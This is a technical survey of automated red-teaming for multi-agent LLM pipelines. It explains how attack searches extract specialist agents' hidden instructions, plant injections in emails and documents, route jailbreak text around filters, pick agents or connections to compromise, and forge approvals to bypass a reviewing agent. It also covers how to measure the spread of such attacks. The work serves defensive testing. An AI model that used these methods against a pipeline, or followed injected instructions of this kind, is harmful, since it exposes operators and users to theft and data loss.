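A search program can propose new attack texts in two main ways. Gradient-based search, which needs the target model's weights, calculates which changes to individual tokens would make a chosen reply more likely, tries some of them and keeps the best. The usual method, GCG, produces strings that look like noise. The other way is to have a language model write readable attacks and revise them after seeing the results. TAP, one such method, develops several attacks in parallel and drops the least promising.

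Hofer and colleagues compared TAP and GCG on AgentDojo, a public benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and chat tasks for single agents. When each method had to find wording that worked across many tasks, TAP succeeded in 45.2% of tests on Qwen3-4B and GCG in 24.1%. A TAP search took 2.4 hours and a GCG search took 21.9, though TAP also called GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. In a smaller test, random token changes did at least as well as changes chosen by gradient (about 33% success against 25%), so the gradients seem to have contributed little.

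The direct comparison covers only one small model, and a better version of GCG might do better. But pipeline testers have further reasons to prefer a language model. Many pipelines use hosted models whose weights the tester can't access. The agents exchange text and call tools, so a tester can't simply trace a gradient from the Payer's action back to the email. A Reader that summarises emails would probably also leave out a meaningless string.

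TAP's results depended heavily on the model that wrote the attacks. When GPT-5-mini wrote them instead of GPT-5, the success rate on Qwen3-4B fell from 45.2% to 10.7%. Models asked to write attacks can also refuse, and some returned an attack that warned the target not to trust it.

### An agent that never meets the user

*Black-Box Red-Teaming of Multi-Agent Systems via Reinforcement Learning* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes ReMAS, a search built for pipelines in which an orchestrator passes the user's request to one of several specialist agents, such as a translator or a programmer, and may reword it first. The attacker is a user who knows a specialist's name or function and wants its hidden instructions.

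Attacks developed directly against a model are less effective in these pipelines because the orchestrator may choose a specialist other than the intended target, or remove the wording that made the attack work. In the MASLeak study, the stolen information also had to reach the final answer. In ReMAS's main setting, the specialist's answer is the final answer, so this extra step isn't needed.

ReMAS trains two attacker models by reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely if they earn a high reward. The first model rewrites an existing attack so that it works on the specialist directly. Its reward compares the specialist's reply with the true instructions:

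R = 0.5 × (1 − D / M) + 0.5 × exp(−3 × |r − t| / t)

Here r and t are the lengths in words of the reply and of the true instructions, M is the larger of the two, and D is the number of words one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. The first half rewards matching words, and the second half rewards a similar length. If the true instructions are 100 words long, a reply with exactly the first 90 words earns 0.82. A reply with only the first 50 earns 0.36, but a 100-word refusal that shares no words with the instructions earns 0.5. The reward can therefore favour a useless reply over one that reveals half of the instructions. This affects only training, because GPT-4o judged the final results with access to the true instructions.

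During training, ReMAS stores rewrites that improved on the original attack, with a short description of each, and shows the model successful examples from similar attacks. The model tended to copy a few high-scoring examples, so the researchers sometimes added a random one. In their tests, the stored examples raised success considerably, and adding random ones usually raised it a little more.

The second attacker model writes a template around the rewritten attack. Its reward uses the same formula to compare the text the specialist receives with the text the attacker wanted to deliver, and is zero if the orchestrator picks another specialist. The first stage trains only on specialists and the second only on orchestrators, which avoids running the whole pipeline thousands of times. In the final test, ReMAS combines the two outputs and submits the result once.

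The baselines were TAP, its simpler predecessor PAIR, and AutoDAN-Turbo, which builds up a library of attack strategies. These are the averages over seven types of specialist:

| Attack | Reached the right specialist | Extracted its instructions | Extractions as a share of those that reached it |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 24% | 6% | 26% |
| TAP | 20% | 4% | 21% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 62% | 21% | 34% |
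| ReMAS | 99% | 81% | 81% |

The last column, which divides the second figure by the first, suggests that reaching the wrong specialist only partly explains why the older attacks failed. Even when they reached the right one, they usually failed. ReMAS's success rate ranged from 62% for the search agent to 89% for the programming and music-generation agents, although all the specialists had explicit instructions to refuse such requests.

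The gap may be smaller against stronger versions of the baselines. Jia and colleagues ran the baselines with the same small attacker model as ReMAS, Qwen2.5-7B, and TAP depends heavily on its attacker model. ReMAS also learned from the specialists' true instructions and the orchestrator's handoffs. The test set was narrow, with two sets of orchestrator instructions and two for each type of specialist. None of these instructions appeared in ReMAS's training, but its starting attacks came from the same pool of 600 used in training.

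Without retraining, ReMAS extracted instructions in 48 to 64% of cases when the pipeline ran on other models, all with nine billion parameters or fewer. It still reached the right specialist almost every time. Jia and colleagues also tested arrangements without an orchestrator that rewords requests, using only the first stage. ReMAS succeeded in over 80% of cases in two of these, and AutoDAN-Turbo also did relatively well. This supports their explanation that the orchestrator weakens attacks designed for single agents.

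### What single-agent searches would need

AutoDojo, by Ma and colleagues, and AutoPI, from Damianakis and Psounis's *AUTOPI* (2026), search for attack text that an outsider could place in an email or web page. Both were built for one agent at a time.

| | ReMAS | AutoDojo | AutoPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | A user | An outsider | An outsider |
| Goal | Hidden instructions | An unauthorised action | An unauthorised action |
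| Feedback during the search | The true instructions and the text handed over, in training only | The number of successes | Success or failure, tool calls and replies |
| Effort per target | One attempt after training | Six rounds | Up to 529 attempts in the full version |

In each round of AutoDojo, a language model reads a ranking of earlier attempts, suggests why they failed and writes one new text. On an agent running GPT-4o-mini, a filter called PIGuard stopped all of AgentDojo's standard attacks, but AutoDojo's texts succeeded in 28% of cases. Without a defence and with the same number of runs, AutoDojo succeeded in 52% of cases and the best of four earlier searches in 23%. AutoDojo had an advantage because two of those searches had supplied some of its starting texts.

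Ma and colleagues also found that vague requests made attacks easier. With PIGuard in place, AutoDojo succeeded in 54% of cases when the user left the choice of action to outside content, and in 17% when the request specified everything. This may matter in pipelines, where agents often take their instructions from other agents' messages.

AutoPI works through a taxonomy of 132 ways to construct an injection. A language model writes one injection for each, and if it fails, the model diagnoses why and uses that diagnosis to write up to three variations. One of the 132 is a false status or error message, similar to the one Triedman and colleagues used to hijack orchestrators, so AutoPI already includes at least one technique that has worked between agents.

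To use these searches on a pipeline, a tester would first have to change the scoring so that it records how far each attack got. The tester could then split the search, as in ReMAS. One part would look for a notebook entry that makes the Checker approve a false invoice, and the other for an email that makes the Reader write this entry. ReMAS's reward for matching words would not suit the second part, because the Reader's job is to summarise. The program should instead check whether the entry contains the new account and marks it as confirmed. Afterwards, the tester would have to run the whole pipeline, because the two parts might not work together.

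In AutoPI, the model that writes the attacks sees the document in which its text will appear. For a pipeline, it should also see what the next agent produced from that text, so that it can learn which details were lost. Finally, the search should test each attack with different requests and notebook contents, much as AutoDojo counts successes across users. Otherwise, it may find an email that works only for one week's invoices.

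### Why a count of successes misleads

Developers often use successful attacks to train a model to resist similar ones. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two published search tools for this purpose. On 560 practice tasks with Qwen3-4B, PISmith broke 69% of the tasks and collected 7,132 successful attack texts, while RL-Hammer broke 33% and collected 4,282. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train one copy of the model on each collection, and tested both copies on 40 different tasks with three new attacks. The strongest attack hijacked the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection in 47.5% of tasks, and the copy trained on RL-Hammer's in 27.5%.

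Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times*, a news report on the paper, gives the counts for these percentages as 19 and 11 tasks. It adds that the researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against the unprotected model. If the two results are treated as independent samples, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −1 to 41 percentage points. He et al. found the same pattern in three of four settings, but the differences in the other settings were only one or two tasks. The experiment is a good counterexample to the assumption that more successful attacks make better training data, but it doesn't show how often the larger collection is worse.

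The likely explanation is mode collapse, in which a search finds a trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, and keeps rewording it. Both tools reward variety, but they measure it by differences in wording. The RL-Hammer paper reports that its tool earned this reward by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text.

PIPETTE, the researchers' own tool, rewards attacks that use new strategies. A language model describes how each successful attack text redirected the agent, and the program reduces these descriptions to a set of recurring strategies. A grader then gives each new attack a score E, from 0 to 1, for how fully the known strategies explain it. A successful attack gets a bonus of 1 − E, and a failed one gets nothing, so the search isn't rewarded for strange texts that don't work.

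PIPETTE collected 8,299 attacks, more than either of the other tools. The copy trained on them did best, with a worst result of 20% under the same training method, so a large collection is no disadvantage if it covers many strategies. But the three collections also differed in size and sampling, so He and colleagues can't attribute the whole improvement to variety. They also haven't checked the grader against human judgement, according to Help Net Security.

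AutoPI's results show the same trade-off between success rate and coverage. Damianakis and Psounis measured coverage by how many of the 34 broader techniques in their taxonomy produced successful attacks. On AgentDojo, with the recent open model Qwen3.6-35B as the target, the full version of AutoPI succeeded on 43% of tasks and with 31 techniques. A version that only varied the benchmark's own attack succeeded on 68% of tasks, with 20 techniques. A rival attacker trained by reinforcement learning succeeded on 84%, with 21 techniques, and over 99% of its successful texts included a claim of authority. The comparison somewhat favours AutoPI, because it searches the same taxonomy that is used to measure coverage. When the researchers compared equal numbers of successes, AutoPI still led, but by a smaller margin, with 22.9 techniques against 20.4 for the best rival.

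These experiments all used single agents. A pipeline tester would also need to record where each attack took effect. If fifty differently worded emails all make the Reader mark a false account as confirmed, they expose one weakness. An email that gets the Planner to skip the Checker exposes a different weakness, even if it uses the same trick.

### People and programs

Automated search takes much less effort per attempt than manual testing. Damianakis and Psounis made about 305,000 attempts on AgentDojo in 96 GPU-hours, more than any team of people could. Each attempt involved only one agent, so the same number of pipeline runs would take more computation. Automated search also requires a copy of the pipeline that resets properly and a check for successful attacks that can't be fooled. Building these may not be worth the effort for a pipeline that a tester will examine only once.

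Programs can make more attempts than people, so they cover a fixed entry point and objective better, provided they don't keep repeating the same kind of attack. People are better at noticing that the objective should change, as some researchers did in the live exercise with six agents. Programs can widen their own search to some extent. *SIRAJ* (Zhou, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) had a model list possible harms from an agent's tools before writing attacks, which increased the variety of harmful outcomes about 2.5 times over simpler methods. But those harms came from the tool list and risk categories that the researchers had chosen.

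Ma and colleagues argue that attacks developed with a person in the loop are neither reproducible nor scalable. They are referring to earlier work in which Nasr and colleagues broke many published defences with success rates above 90%, so human involvement can be effective even if it is hard to repeat. Another team can rerun an automated search with the same settings, but the search may find different attacks, especially if the provider has since changed the model.

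None of these studies had people and programs attack the same multi-agent pipeline with equal budgets. A fair comparison would give both the same entry point, objective and number of runs, and count the distinct weaknesses each found as well as their successful attacks.

So far, there is some evidence for combining handwritten attacks with automated search. With 529 attempts per task on Qwen3.6-35B, varying AgentDojo's standard handwritten attack succeeded on 67% of tasks, while AutoPI's full search succeeded on 43%. On a second benchmark, where the same handwritten attack had failed in all 41 scenarios, varying it succeeded in 12 and the full search succeeded in 14. A person who has found one email that fools the Reader could therefore give it to a program to vary, but starting from a weak email may work no better than starting without one.

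## Automated search for where to attack

Better wording helps an attack only if the text enters the pipeline in a useful place. A program can also search over which agent to attack, which connection to tamper with, or when to act during a run.

### Choosing a place and a text together

The tester wants a location v and content x that solve this problem:

maximise P(success | v, x), where the attacker can reach v and the search uses at most B runs.

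An attack succeeds when it achieves the attacker's end-to-end objective, such as getting money into an unapproved account. It can target one agent, a group of agents, a connection, a route through several agents or a step in a run.

The choices of location and text depend on each other. A note that would persuade the Checker may have no effect on the Planner, so the best text for one location may be useless at another. A dangerous location can also show a low success rate because the text was poor.

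Testing every group of agents that an attacker might control soon becomes impractical as a pipeline grows, because n agents form 2^n − 1 groups. Suppose a tester has 50 texts, tries each one ten times on every group, and needs two minutes per run (illustrative figures). Four agents form 15 groups, which require 7,500 runs, or about ten days. Ten agents form 1,023 groups, and the same test takes almost two years. The number of routes between agents grows even faster. If every agent can talk to every other, there are 5 routes between two given agents in a pipeline of four and 109,601 in a pipeline of ten, counting only routes that visit no agent twice. One-way connections increase only from 12 to 90, so they are faster to search. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to rank locations before doing most of their runs.

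### A route from an exposed agent

*Don't Trust Your Upstream* (Liang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) considers an outside attacker who wants to control an agent that can run commands or change files but reads no outside material. The attacker can plant text on a web page or in a document, send ordinary requests to the pipeline and read its final answers. The attack begins with requests that make the agents disclose their roles and connections, as MASLeak's did. An automated program then lists the agents that read outside material as possible entry points and the agents with dangerous tools as possible targets.

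To choose a route between them, it gives each agent a contamination score T between 0 and 1. The entry agent starts at 1 and the others at 0. At each step t, the score of agent i rises according to the scores of the agents that send it messages:

I_i(t) = (average of T_j(t − 1) over all agents j that send to i)^p

T_i(t) = T_i(t − 1) + (1 − T_i(t − 1)) × I_i(t)

The exponent p is greater than 1, which weakens faint influence. Suppose the Checker receives messages from a fully contaminated Planner and an agent that stays clean, so their average score is 0.5. With p = 1.4, the Checker's score is 0.38 after one step, 0.61 after two and 0.76 after three. A route's total is the sum of its agents' scores, each multiplied by δ^d, where d is the number of handoffs from the entry and δ is at most 1. The program picks the route with the highest total and writes an instruction for each agent on it.

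This total tends to favour long routes because every agent adds to it, and it isn't a probability of success. If each handoff independently had an 80% chance of passing the attack on, the attack would get through three handoffs 51% of the time and six only 26%. Yet in one test, the program chose a route with six handoffs when the shortest had three. Liang and colleagues argue that influence builds up as agents are repeatedly exposed to the attack.

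They tested the method on three frameworks with GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, all now outdated. The attack succeeded in 40 to 78% of runs, depending on the configuration. They also tried the shortest route, and an attack without any map that spread its text as widely as possible. These are the results for harmful actions, such as deleting files, with DeepSeek-R1 in the LangManus framework:

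| Structure | Highest-scoring route | Shortest route | No map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 58% | 58% | 8% |
| Chain | 50% | 50% | 6% |
| Ring | 56% | 60% | 8% |
| Star, with a central agent | 64% | 44% | 8% |
| Mesh, with many cross-connections | 48% | 22% | 6% |

The scoring rule mattered only in the star and the mesh, where the attacker had several routes to choose from. The long routes did better there, which supports the idea that repeated exposure helps. The last column probably overstates the value of the route itself, because an attacker without a map also can't tailor an instruction to each agent's role.

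The scores also predict success rates poorly. In a one-way chain, each agent receives messages from only one other, so the formula gives every agent the maximum score of 1. Across all frameworks and models, attacks on chains succeeded in 40 to 70% of runs.

Liang and colleagues then attacked two public applications, a research assistant with eight agents and a trading system with twelve. They revised each attack up to ten times and counted a scenario as a success if any version worked, which happened in 17 of 20 scenarios (85%). Two attacks failed because the planted content ended up in an output file that no agent read again. The third failed because it was planted in a table of market figures, where the software reduced the text to numbers. A tester could have predicted all three failures by checking what happens to the data at each step.

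### Splitting an attack across several routes

Some networks limit how much text a connection can carry and put safety filters on only some connections. Khan, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Agents Under Siege*, treat an attack on such a network as a flow problem, similar to moving goods through a road network as cheaply as possible. If f(u, w) is the number of tokens sent from agent u to agent w, and G(u, w) is the risk of detection per token, the attacker solves:

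minimise the sum of G(u, w) × f(u, w) over all connections.

The problem is to get as many tokens to the target as the network allows, without exceeding any connection's limit and with every agent in between sending on as many tokens as it receives. Standard software can solve it. Because the pieces may arrive in any order, a second search looks for wording that works on average over all orders. The attacker needs to know part of the network, the limits and filters, and which type of model the target agent uses.

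On JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, the attack made the target produce the forbidden answer in 41 to 81% of cases on average, depending on the model. The plain request never worked, and GCG, the gradient-based search, succeeded in 0 to 32% of cases. All the models were old and had nine billion parameters or fewer. Success required only harmful text, not a harmful action. The baselines differed from the full attack in both wording and routing, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the routing.

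The formulation has two weaknesses for a pipeline tester. First, it sends as many tokens as the routes can carry, even when the attack needs fewer. If an unfiltered route can carry 60 tokens and a filtered one 100 (illustrative figures), the solution sends 160 over both, even though a 50-token attack could have avoided the filter. Fixing the total at the length of the attack would solve this. Second, the formulation assumes that agents pass on everything they receive, which is harder to fix. The agents in Khan and colleagues' network do this, but the Reader in the invoice pipeline writes summaries.

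### Which agents matter in a group

An attacker who controls two agents may achieve far more than either agent could alone. The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, divides a group's result among its members. To apply it to attacks, imagine compromising the agents one at a time in a random order. An agent's value is the average amount by which the success rate rises when that agent joins, taken over all possible orders. If s(A) is the success rate when the attacker controls the group A, and there are n agents, the value of agent i is:

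φ_i = sum over all groups A without i of [ |A|! × (n − |A| − 1)! / n! ] × [ s(A ∪ {i}) − s(A) ]

Here |A| is the number of agents in A, and the fraction with factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the members of A come before i.

Suppose an attacker wants the invoice pipeline to send money to an unapproved account. In this illustrative example, the attacker's success rate is zero when no agent is compromised.

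| Compromised agents | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Reader | 0.2 |
| Checker | 0.1 |
| Payer | 0.1 |
| Reader and Checker | 0.6 |
| Reader and Payer | 0.3 |
| Checker and Payer | 0.9 |
| All three | 1.0 |

There are six possible orders. The Checker comes first in two of them and adds 0.1 each time. In one order it follows only the Reader and adds 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, and in another it follows only the Payer and adds 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. It comes last in the remaining two and adds 1.0 − 0.3 = 0.7 each time. Its value is therefore (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.4 + 0.8 + 0.7 + 0.7) / 6, or about 0.47. The same calculation gives about 0.22 for the Reader and 0.32 for the Payer. The three values add up to 1.0, the success rate with all three agents compromised.

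The Reader is the best target for an attacker who can control only one agent. The Checker contributes most to attacks on groups of agents, and the best pair to control is the Checker and the Payer.

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MASTRIKE*, used this idea to build an attack called MAStrike, which also measures how well each pair of agents works together. It takes the success rate with both agents compromised, subtracts the rates with each compromised alone, repeats the comparison with other agents compromised as well, and averages the results. For the Checker and the Payer, the first comparison gives 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.7. With the Reader also compromised, it gives 1.0 − 0.6 − 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.3, so the average is 0.5. The average is 0.1 for the Reader and the Checker, and −0.2 for the Reader and the Payer.

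The program selects the group with the highest sum of Shapley values and pair scores. In the example, the Checker and Payer together score 1.28, the Reader and Checker 0.78, and the Reader and Payer 0.33. The pairs' attack success rates follow the same order. If the attacker could control only one agent, the rule would select the Checker, which has the highest Shapley value, but attacking the Reader succeeds twice as often. A tester choosing a single target should therefore use the measured success rates instead.

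MAStrike works as follows:

1. Collect sample tasks in which the attacker wants a forbidden action.
2. Replace the outputs of different groups of agents with coordinated false messages, and record how often the action takes place.
3. Calculate the Shapley values and pair scores for each sample task.
4. For a new task, average these figures, giving more weight to similar tasks, and select a group.
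5. Have a language model write attacks for all agents in the group, run the system, and revise the attacks after each failure.

The attacker knows every agent's role and connections and can read the agents' messages, but can't compromise the agent that holds the forbidden tool, which in the invoice example would be the Payer.

Xu and colleagues tested systems for finance, software engineering and customer relations, with two agents compromised:

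| Model | MAStrike | Best of four earlier methods |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 55.6% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.0% | 19.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 61.8% | 1.0% |

He and colleagues' Agent-in-the-Middle attack, one of the earlier methods, failed every time. The large gap shows that MAStrike suits these systems much better, but the researchers designed the benchmark so that an attack needed several agents to cooperate. MAStrike also revised its texts after failures, while three of the four baselines used their original prompts with some adaptation. Measuring how much the choice of agents contributes would require giving the same attack writer a randomly chosen pair of agents.

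The rates for customer relations were the lowest, between 2.5% and 35%, but this is weak evidence that the systems resisted the attacks. The same systems completed between 0% and 2.5% of ordinary tasks about sales deals, so some attacks may have failed because the agents couldn't do the work.

Only a few agents had substantial Shapley values, and which ones did depended on the task. An agent that retrieved transactions mattered for payment attacks but little for others. In one finance attack, the attacker wanted to reset a customer's password from an unfamiliar device, and compromised the agent that verified identity and the agent that judged whether to trust the device. A third agent warned of suspicious activity, but the system reset the password because the other checks looked satisfactory. Compromising only one of the two agents might not have exposed this weakness, since the other could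 have objected.

### Which connections to test first

An attack can also start on a connection between two honest agents. Li, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *MESA*, rank connections by how much damage a false message on each would probably do. The method needs a map of the agents and a set of ordinary tasks, and it calculates eight measures for each connection:

- Three measure how much the shortest routes between agents depend on the connection and whether there is another way round.
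- Three count how many other contacts the sender and receiver have. More contacts lower the score, because an agent with other sources can check a message.
- One is the drop in accuracy on ordinary tasks after removing the connection.
- One is the drop in accuracy after replacing its messages with filler that contains no information.

The program ranks the connections on each measure from 0 to 1, with 1 as the most dangerous. A connection's final score is the unweighted average of its eight ranks. Li et al. also tried learning the weights from successful attacks, but this did slightly worse on structures and models left out of training.

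To test the ranking, they had a language model rewrite the messages on one connection at a time so that they were relevant but wrong. An attack succeeded if the system had solved the task correctly before and now got it wrong, for example by approving a refund it should have denied. In a customer-service system, the connections that each method ranked highest accounted for these shares of all successful attacks:

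| Connections selected | MESA | Map measures only | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 33.9% | 16.9% | 15.5% |
| Top 20% | 42.9% | 24.9% | 22.0% |

Random selection covers more than its nominal share at least partly because the method rounds up to a whole connection, and one connection is a quarter of a four-connection chain. The best possible ranking, made from the attack results themselves, covered 39.6% in the top 10%, and MESA came fairly close to that. Most of MESA's advantage over random selection came from the two measures that require running the system.

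Li and colleagues used attack results from the customer-service system to decide which of eleven candidate measures to keep, so their description of the ranking as requiring no attack results is accurate only once the formula is fixed. The figures in the table come from the same system and may therefore be somewhat optimistic.

When the attacker could tamper with two connections at once, attacks succeeded 48% of the time on the highest-ranked pair, 35% on random pairs and 26% on the lowest-ranked pair. With five connections, choosing by rank was no better than choosing at random. Two of the eight structures had five or fewer connections, so the attacker could tamper with every connection in them however the targets were chosen.

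The most damaging connections are often the hardest to reach. In a ring structure, false messages from internal agents such as the supervisor succeeded about 70% of the time. Messages that an outsider could influence through user requests or customer records succeeded 5 to 18% of the time across structures. A tester who assumes an outside attacker should first exclude the connections that this attacker can't influence and then rank the rest.

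The ranking was also less useful when agents shared the same information. In the customer-service system, each agent saw only part of the facts, so one false message could mislead the supervisor. In a debate where all agents had the same question, attacks succeeded in at most 7% of cases on average, and the harm was spread more evenly.

A connection that matters little in ordinary work can still be useful to an attacker. Suppose the invoice pipeline had a separate connection for confirming changes of bank account, which suppliers rarely request. Removing it would hardly affect a week of normal invoices, so MESA's last two measures would be close to zero for that connection. Yet a false confirmation there could send money to a thief. To detect this risk, the tester would need to include some account changes among the ordinary tasks.

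### When to act during a run

A false bank account in the notebook can mislead the Checker before it approves an invoice but not afterwards. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mobile Probe*, search for the right moment in a simpler setting, with single agents that operate phone apps. Many tests place an attack on a fixed screen and count an agent as safe if it never opens that screen. Their method, MobileProbe, first lets the agent complete the task without an attack and records its path. It keeps the screens on which an outsider could have placed text, such as a message or a product review, and scores each from 1 to 5 on three questions:

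- How closely does the visible content relate to the attacker's aim?
- Is the agent about to do something important or irreversible?
- Is the agent's own reasoning already close to what the attacker wants?

The program selects the screen with the highest average. It then writes several attack texts, discards those that look out of place, runs the rest and revises the best ones until an attack succeeds or the budget runs out. If the agent's path contains no suitable screen, MobileProbe records that it couldn't place an attack in that task.

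Jin and colleagues built 83 attack cases in 12 apps and tested three kinds of agent. They report that their attacks succeeded more often than handwritten attacks, attacks that a language model wrote without revision, and earlier automated searches adapted to phones. The comparison measures the combined effect of choosing the screen and writing the attack.

The search is defined as a joint choice of step and text, but the program picks a screen before it writes any text. If it picks the wrong screen, better wording may not help. For a pipeline, a tester could keep the two or three best steps and try several texts at each. The score would also have to cover more than one agent, since the email the Reader opens may take effect only when the Checker makes its decision.

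### What the rankings depend on

These methods require different knowledge and different preparation:

| Method | What it selects | What the attacker or tester must know | Main work before the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topology-guided attack | Entry, target and route | Nothing about the structure at first | Questions through the normal interface |
| Flow-based attack | Amount of text per connection | Part of the network, its limits and filters, and the target model's type | Calculating the flow and finding text that works in any order |
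| MAStrike | Group of agents | Roles, connections and messages | Attacks by many groups on sample tasks |
| MESA | Connection | The map and typical tasks | Ordinary runs with connections removed or masked |
| MobileProbe | Step in a single agent's run | Where outsiders can place text | An ordinary run for each task |

A company testing its own pipeline usually has a map of the agents' roles and connections. The MASLeak study found that an outsider may be able to reconstruct this map. Liang and colleagues used questions to recover roles and connections, with an average accuracy score of 0.94 out of 1.

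The number of runs needed to evaluate groups of agents depends on the number of agents and the number of repeats. In the finance system, the attacker could compromise six agents, and Xu and colleagues tested all 64 possible groups, including the empty one. Running each group once on each of a domain's 80 sample tasks would take 5,120 runs before the attack itself began. For the larger systems, they tested a sample of mostly small groups. Small samples of runs can reverse a ranking. In the invoice example, if the tester attacks the Reader and the Checker separately in 20 runs each, there is about a 25% chance that attacks on the Checker will succeed at least as often as attacks on the Reader, although their true success rate is half as high.

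Routes may also change between the ranking and the attack. Yang and colleagues note that many studies keep the agents, connections and roles fixed, while deployed systems may create agents or redirect messages during a run. MESA requires connections that persist from one run to the next, and its developers recommend repeating the ranking after any component changes. A tester can also record how often each connection is active. For illustration, if the Planner sends one invoice in five to a second Checker, and attacks on that connection succeed half the time when it is active, the overall success rate is 10%.

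A ranking applies to only one objective. Suppose the attacker wants to stop the company from paying newly arrived invoices, and blocking any one of the Reader, the Checker or the Payer always achieves this. The success rate is then 1 for every group, and each agent has a Shapley value of one third, so the Checker, which mattered most for stealing money, is no more important than the others. A tester with both objectives needs two rankings and should reserve some runs for locations that rank low in both. Even for the single objective in the customer-service tests, about two thirds of the successful attacks started outside MESA's top 10% of connections.

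## Measuring spread and the privileges reached

An attack that compromises the Reader may end there, or it may reach the Payer and leave a false entry in the notebook for months. The blast radius of a compromised input is the agents, data and tools it can affect, and for how long. To measure it, a tester has to distinguish what an attack could reach, what it reached in test runs and what harm it did.

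The tester can use the map of connections and permissions to work out what an attack could reach, without running anything. In the invoice pipeline, the agents share a notebook, so a single email could reach all four and every permission they have. This is the worst case, provided the map is complete. Test runs show what one set of attacks reached with the current models, and a better attack might reach more.

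An attack can also reach an agent without doing harm. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) describes twelve injection texts aimed at a defended team of robot agents. Earlier versions kept the attacker's content in shared memory for up to 29 consecutive steps, but the closest they came to harm was making a robot stand idle at one step and refuse to handle food. The last version entered a second robot's memory in every run and made that robot carry out a harmful action, but only after the robot had finished its own task. A test that stopped at the end of the task would have detected the contamination but missed the harmful action.

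Common benchmarks don't measure spread. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) notes that two of them, HarmBench and AgentHarm, evaluate each agent in isolation.

### What to count

| Measure | What the tester records | Example in the invoice pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Agents affected | The number of different agents whose output or action the attack changed | Two, if the Reader writes a false note and the Checker approves it |
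| Hops | The number of handoffs that the attacker's influence got through | One, from the Reader to the Checker |
| Privileges gained | What the attacker can do through the agents but couldn't do at the start | Approve an invoice |
| Persistence | The time, or the number of further runs, for which the attack has effects after the source is gone | Payments to the false account after someone has deleted the email |
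| Recovery | The time and work needed before ordinary runs show no effect | A corrected notebook, cancelled approvals and a series of clean runs |

An agent that has only read the malicious text is exposed, not affected. Malla and Siby label a run inconclusive if the attack never reached the agents and no agent warned the user. They also record warnings separately from attack success, because an agent can avoid the harmful action without recognising the attack.

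Counting messages is a poor substitute for counting agents. In Microsoft's live test, the relay message kept circulating among the same six agents, so a message count would exaggerate its spread. Average depth can also mislead, because it doesn't show at which handoff most attacks stop. Wang and Zhang (2026) measured the share of attacks that passed each stage of a relay between agents, and found that self-copying attacks stopped when an agent summarised text before saving it to memory.

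### The spread from one email

Suppose the Reader passes on a poisoned instruction with probability 0.5. If it does, the Checker approves the false invoice with probability 0.4, and if the Checker approves, the Payer transfers the money with probability 0.9. The Planner only assigns the work, so the example leaves it out. An agent counts as affected when it writes the false note, gives the approval or completes the payment. All figures are illustrative.

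End-to-end success = 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.18

Expected agents affected = 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.4) + (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9) = 0.88

The second figure treats a false note and a payment as equally serious. To distinguish them, the tester can give each agent a weight for its privileges, such as 1 for the Reader, 2 for the Checker and 10 for the Payer:

Weighted reach = (1 × 0.5) + (2 × 0.2) + (10 × 0.18) = 2.7

Now suppose the company adds an authorisation check outside the models, such as the protected supplier register, and that it always stops this payment.

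| Measure | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Agents the attack could affect | 3 | 2 |
| Agents affected per run, on average | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| Weighted reach per run | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| Runs that end in a payment | 18% | 0% |

The check prevents the theft but leaves the Reader and the Checker as easy to fool as before. Their errors could still do damage elsewhere, for example if another program acted on the Checker's approvals without consulting the register. The result also depends on how an affected agent is defined. If the Payer counted as affected when it requested the transfer, the average would stay at 0.88 with the check in place.

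The weights are a judgement about how serious each privilege is, and they can change how effective a defence appears. With equal weights, the check reduces the attack's reach by 20%. With weights of 1, 2 and 10, the reduction is 67%, and with a weight of 100 for the Payer it is 95%. The tester should therefore choose the weights before seeing the results and also report the unweighted figures.

The runs also differ in ways the averages don't show. Without the check, half of the runs affect no agent, 30% stop after the Reader, 2% stop after the Checker and 18% end in a payment. The tester can measure the financial harm directly in euros. At 4,800 euros per false invoice, the expected loss is 0.18 × 4,800, or 864 euros per poisoned email.

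### A compromised reviewer and a blocked action

In a September 2026 experiment, Safin, Zisad and colleagues (*Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*) measured the compromise of a reviewing agent separately from the action that followed. Their pipeline has four agents. A Supervisor, an ordinary program, passes each task to a Researcher, then to a Validator that reviews it, and finally to an Executor that can change a database of 1,000 email records. The Researcher and the Validator run on Gemma 4 31B. The pipeline should carry out 36 of the 60 test tasks and refuse the other 24.

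The researchers tested two attacks. They call the first one memory poisoning, but it replaces the Validator with a program that forges an approval for every task without calling the model. In the second attack, all the agents are honest, and the Researcher retrieves a document that contains a forged approval.

One part of the authorisation layer checks a signed token, a code that is made with a secret key and ties an approval to a single task. The other part looks up whether a policy permits the action. The researchers ran each attack with and without this layer, using three random seeds, which gave 180 runs per combination.

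| Attack | Authorisation | Validator's review bypassed | Unsafe tasks carried out | Legitimate tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced Validator | Off | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Replaced Validator | On | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Forged approval in a document | Off | 0% | 0% | 59.3% |
| Forged approval in a document | On | 0% | 0% | 49.1% |

The third column shows 100% because the attack, by design, removes the Validator's judgement altogether, so the figure does not measure how easily an outsider could fool the model. The useful result is that unsafe actions fell from 100% to 0% while the Validator stayed compromised.

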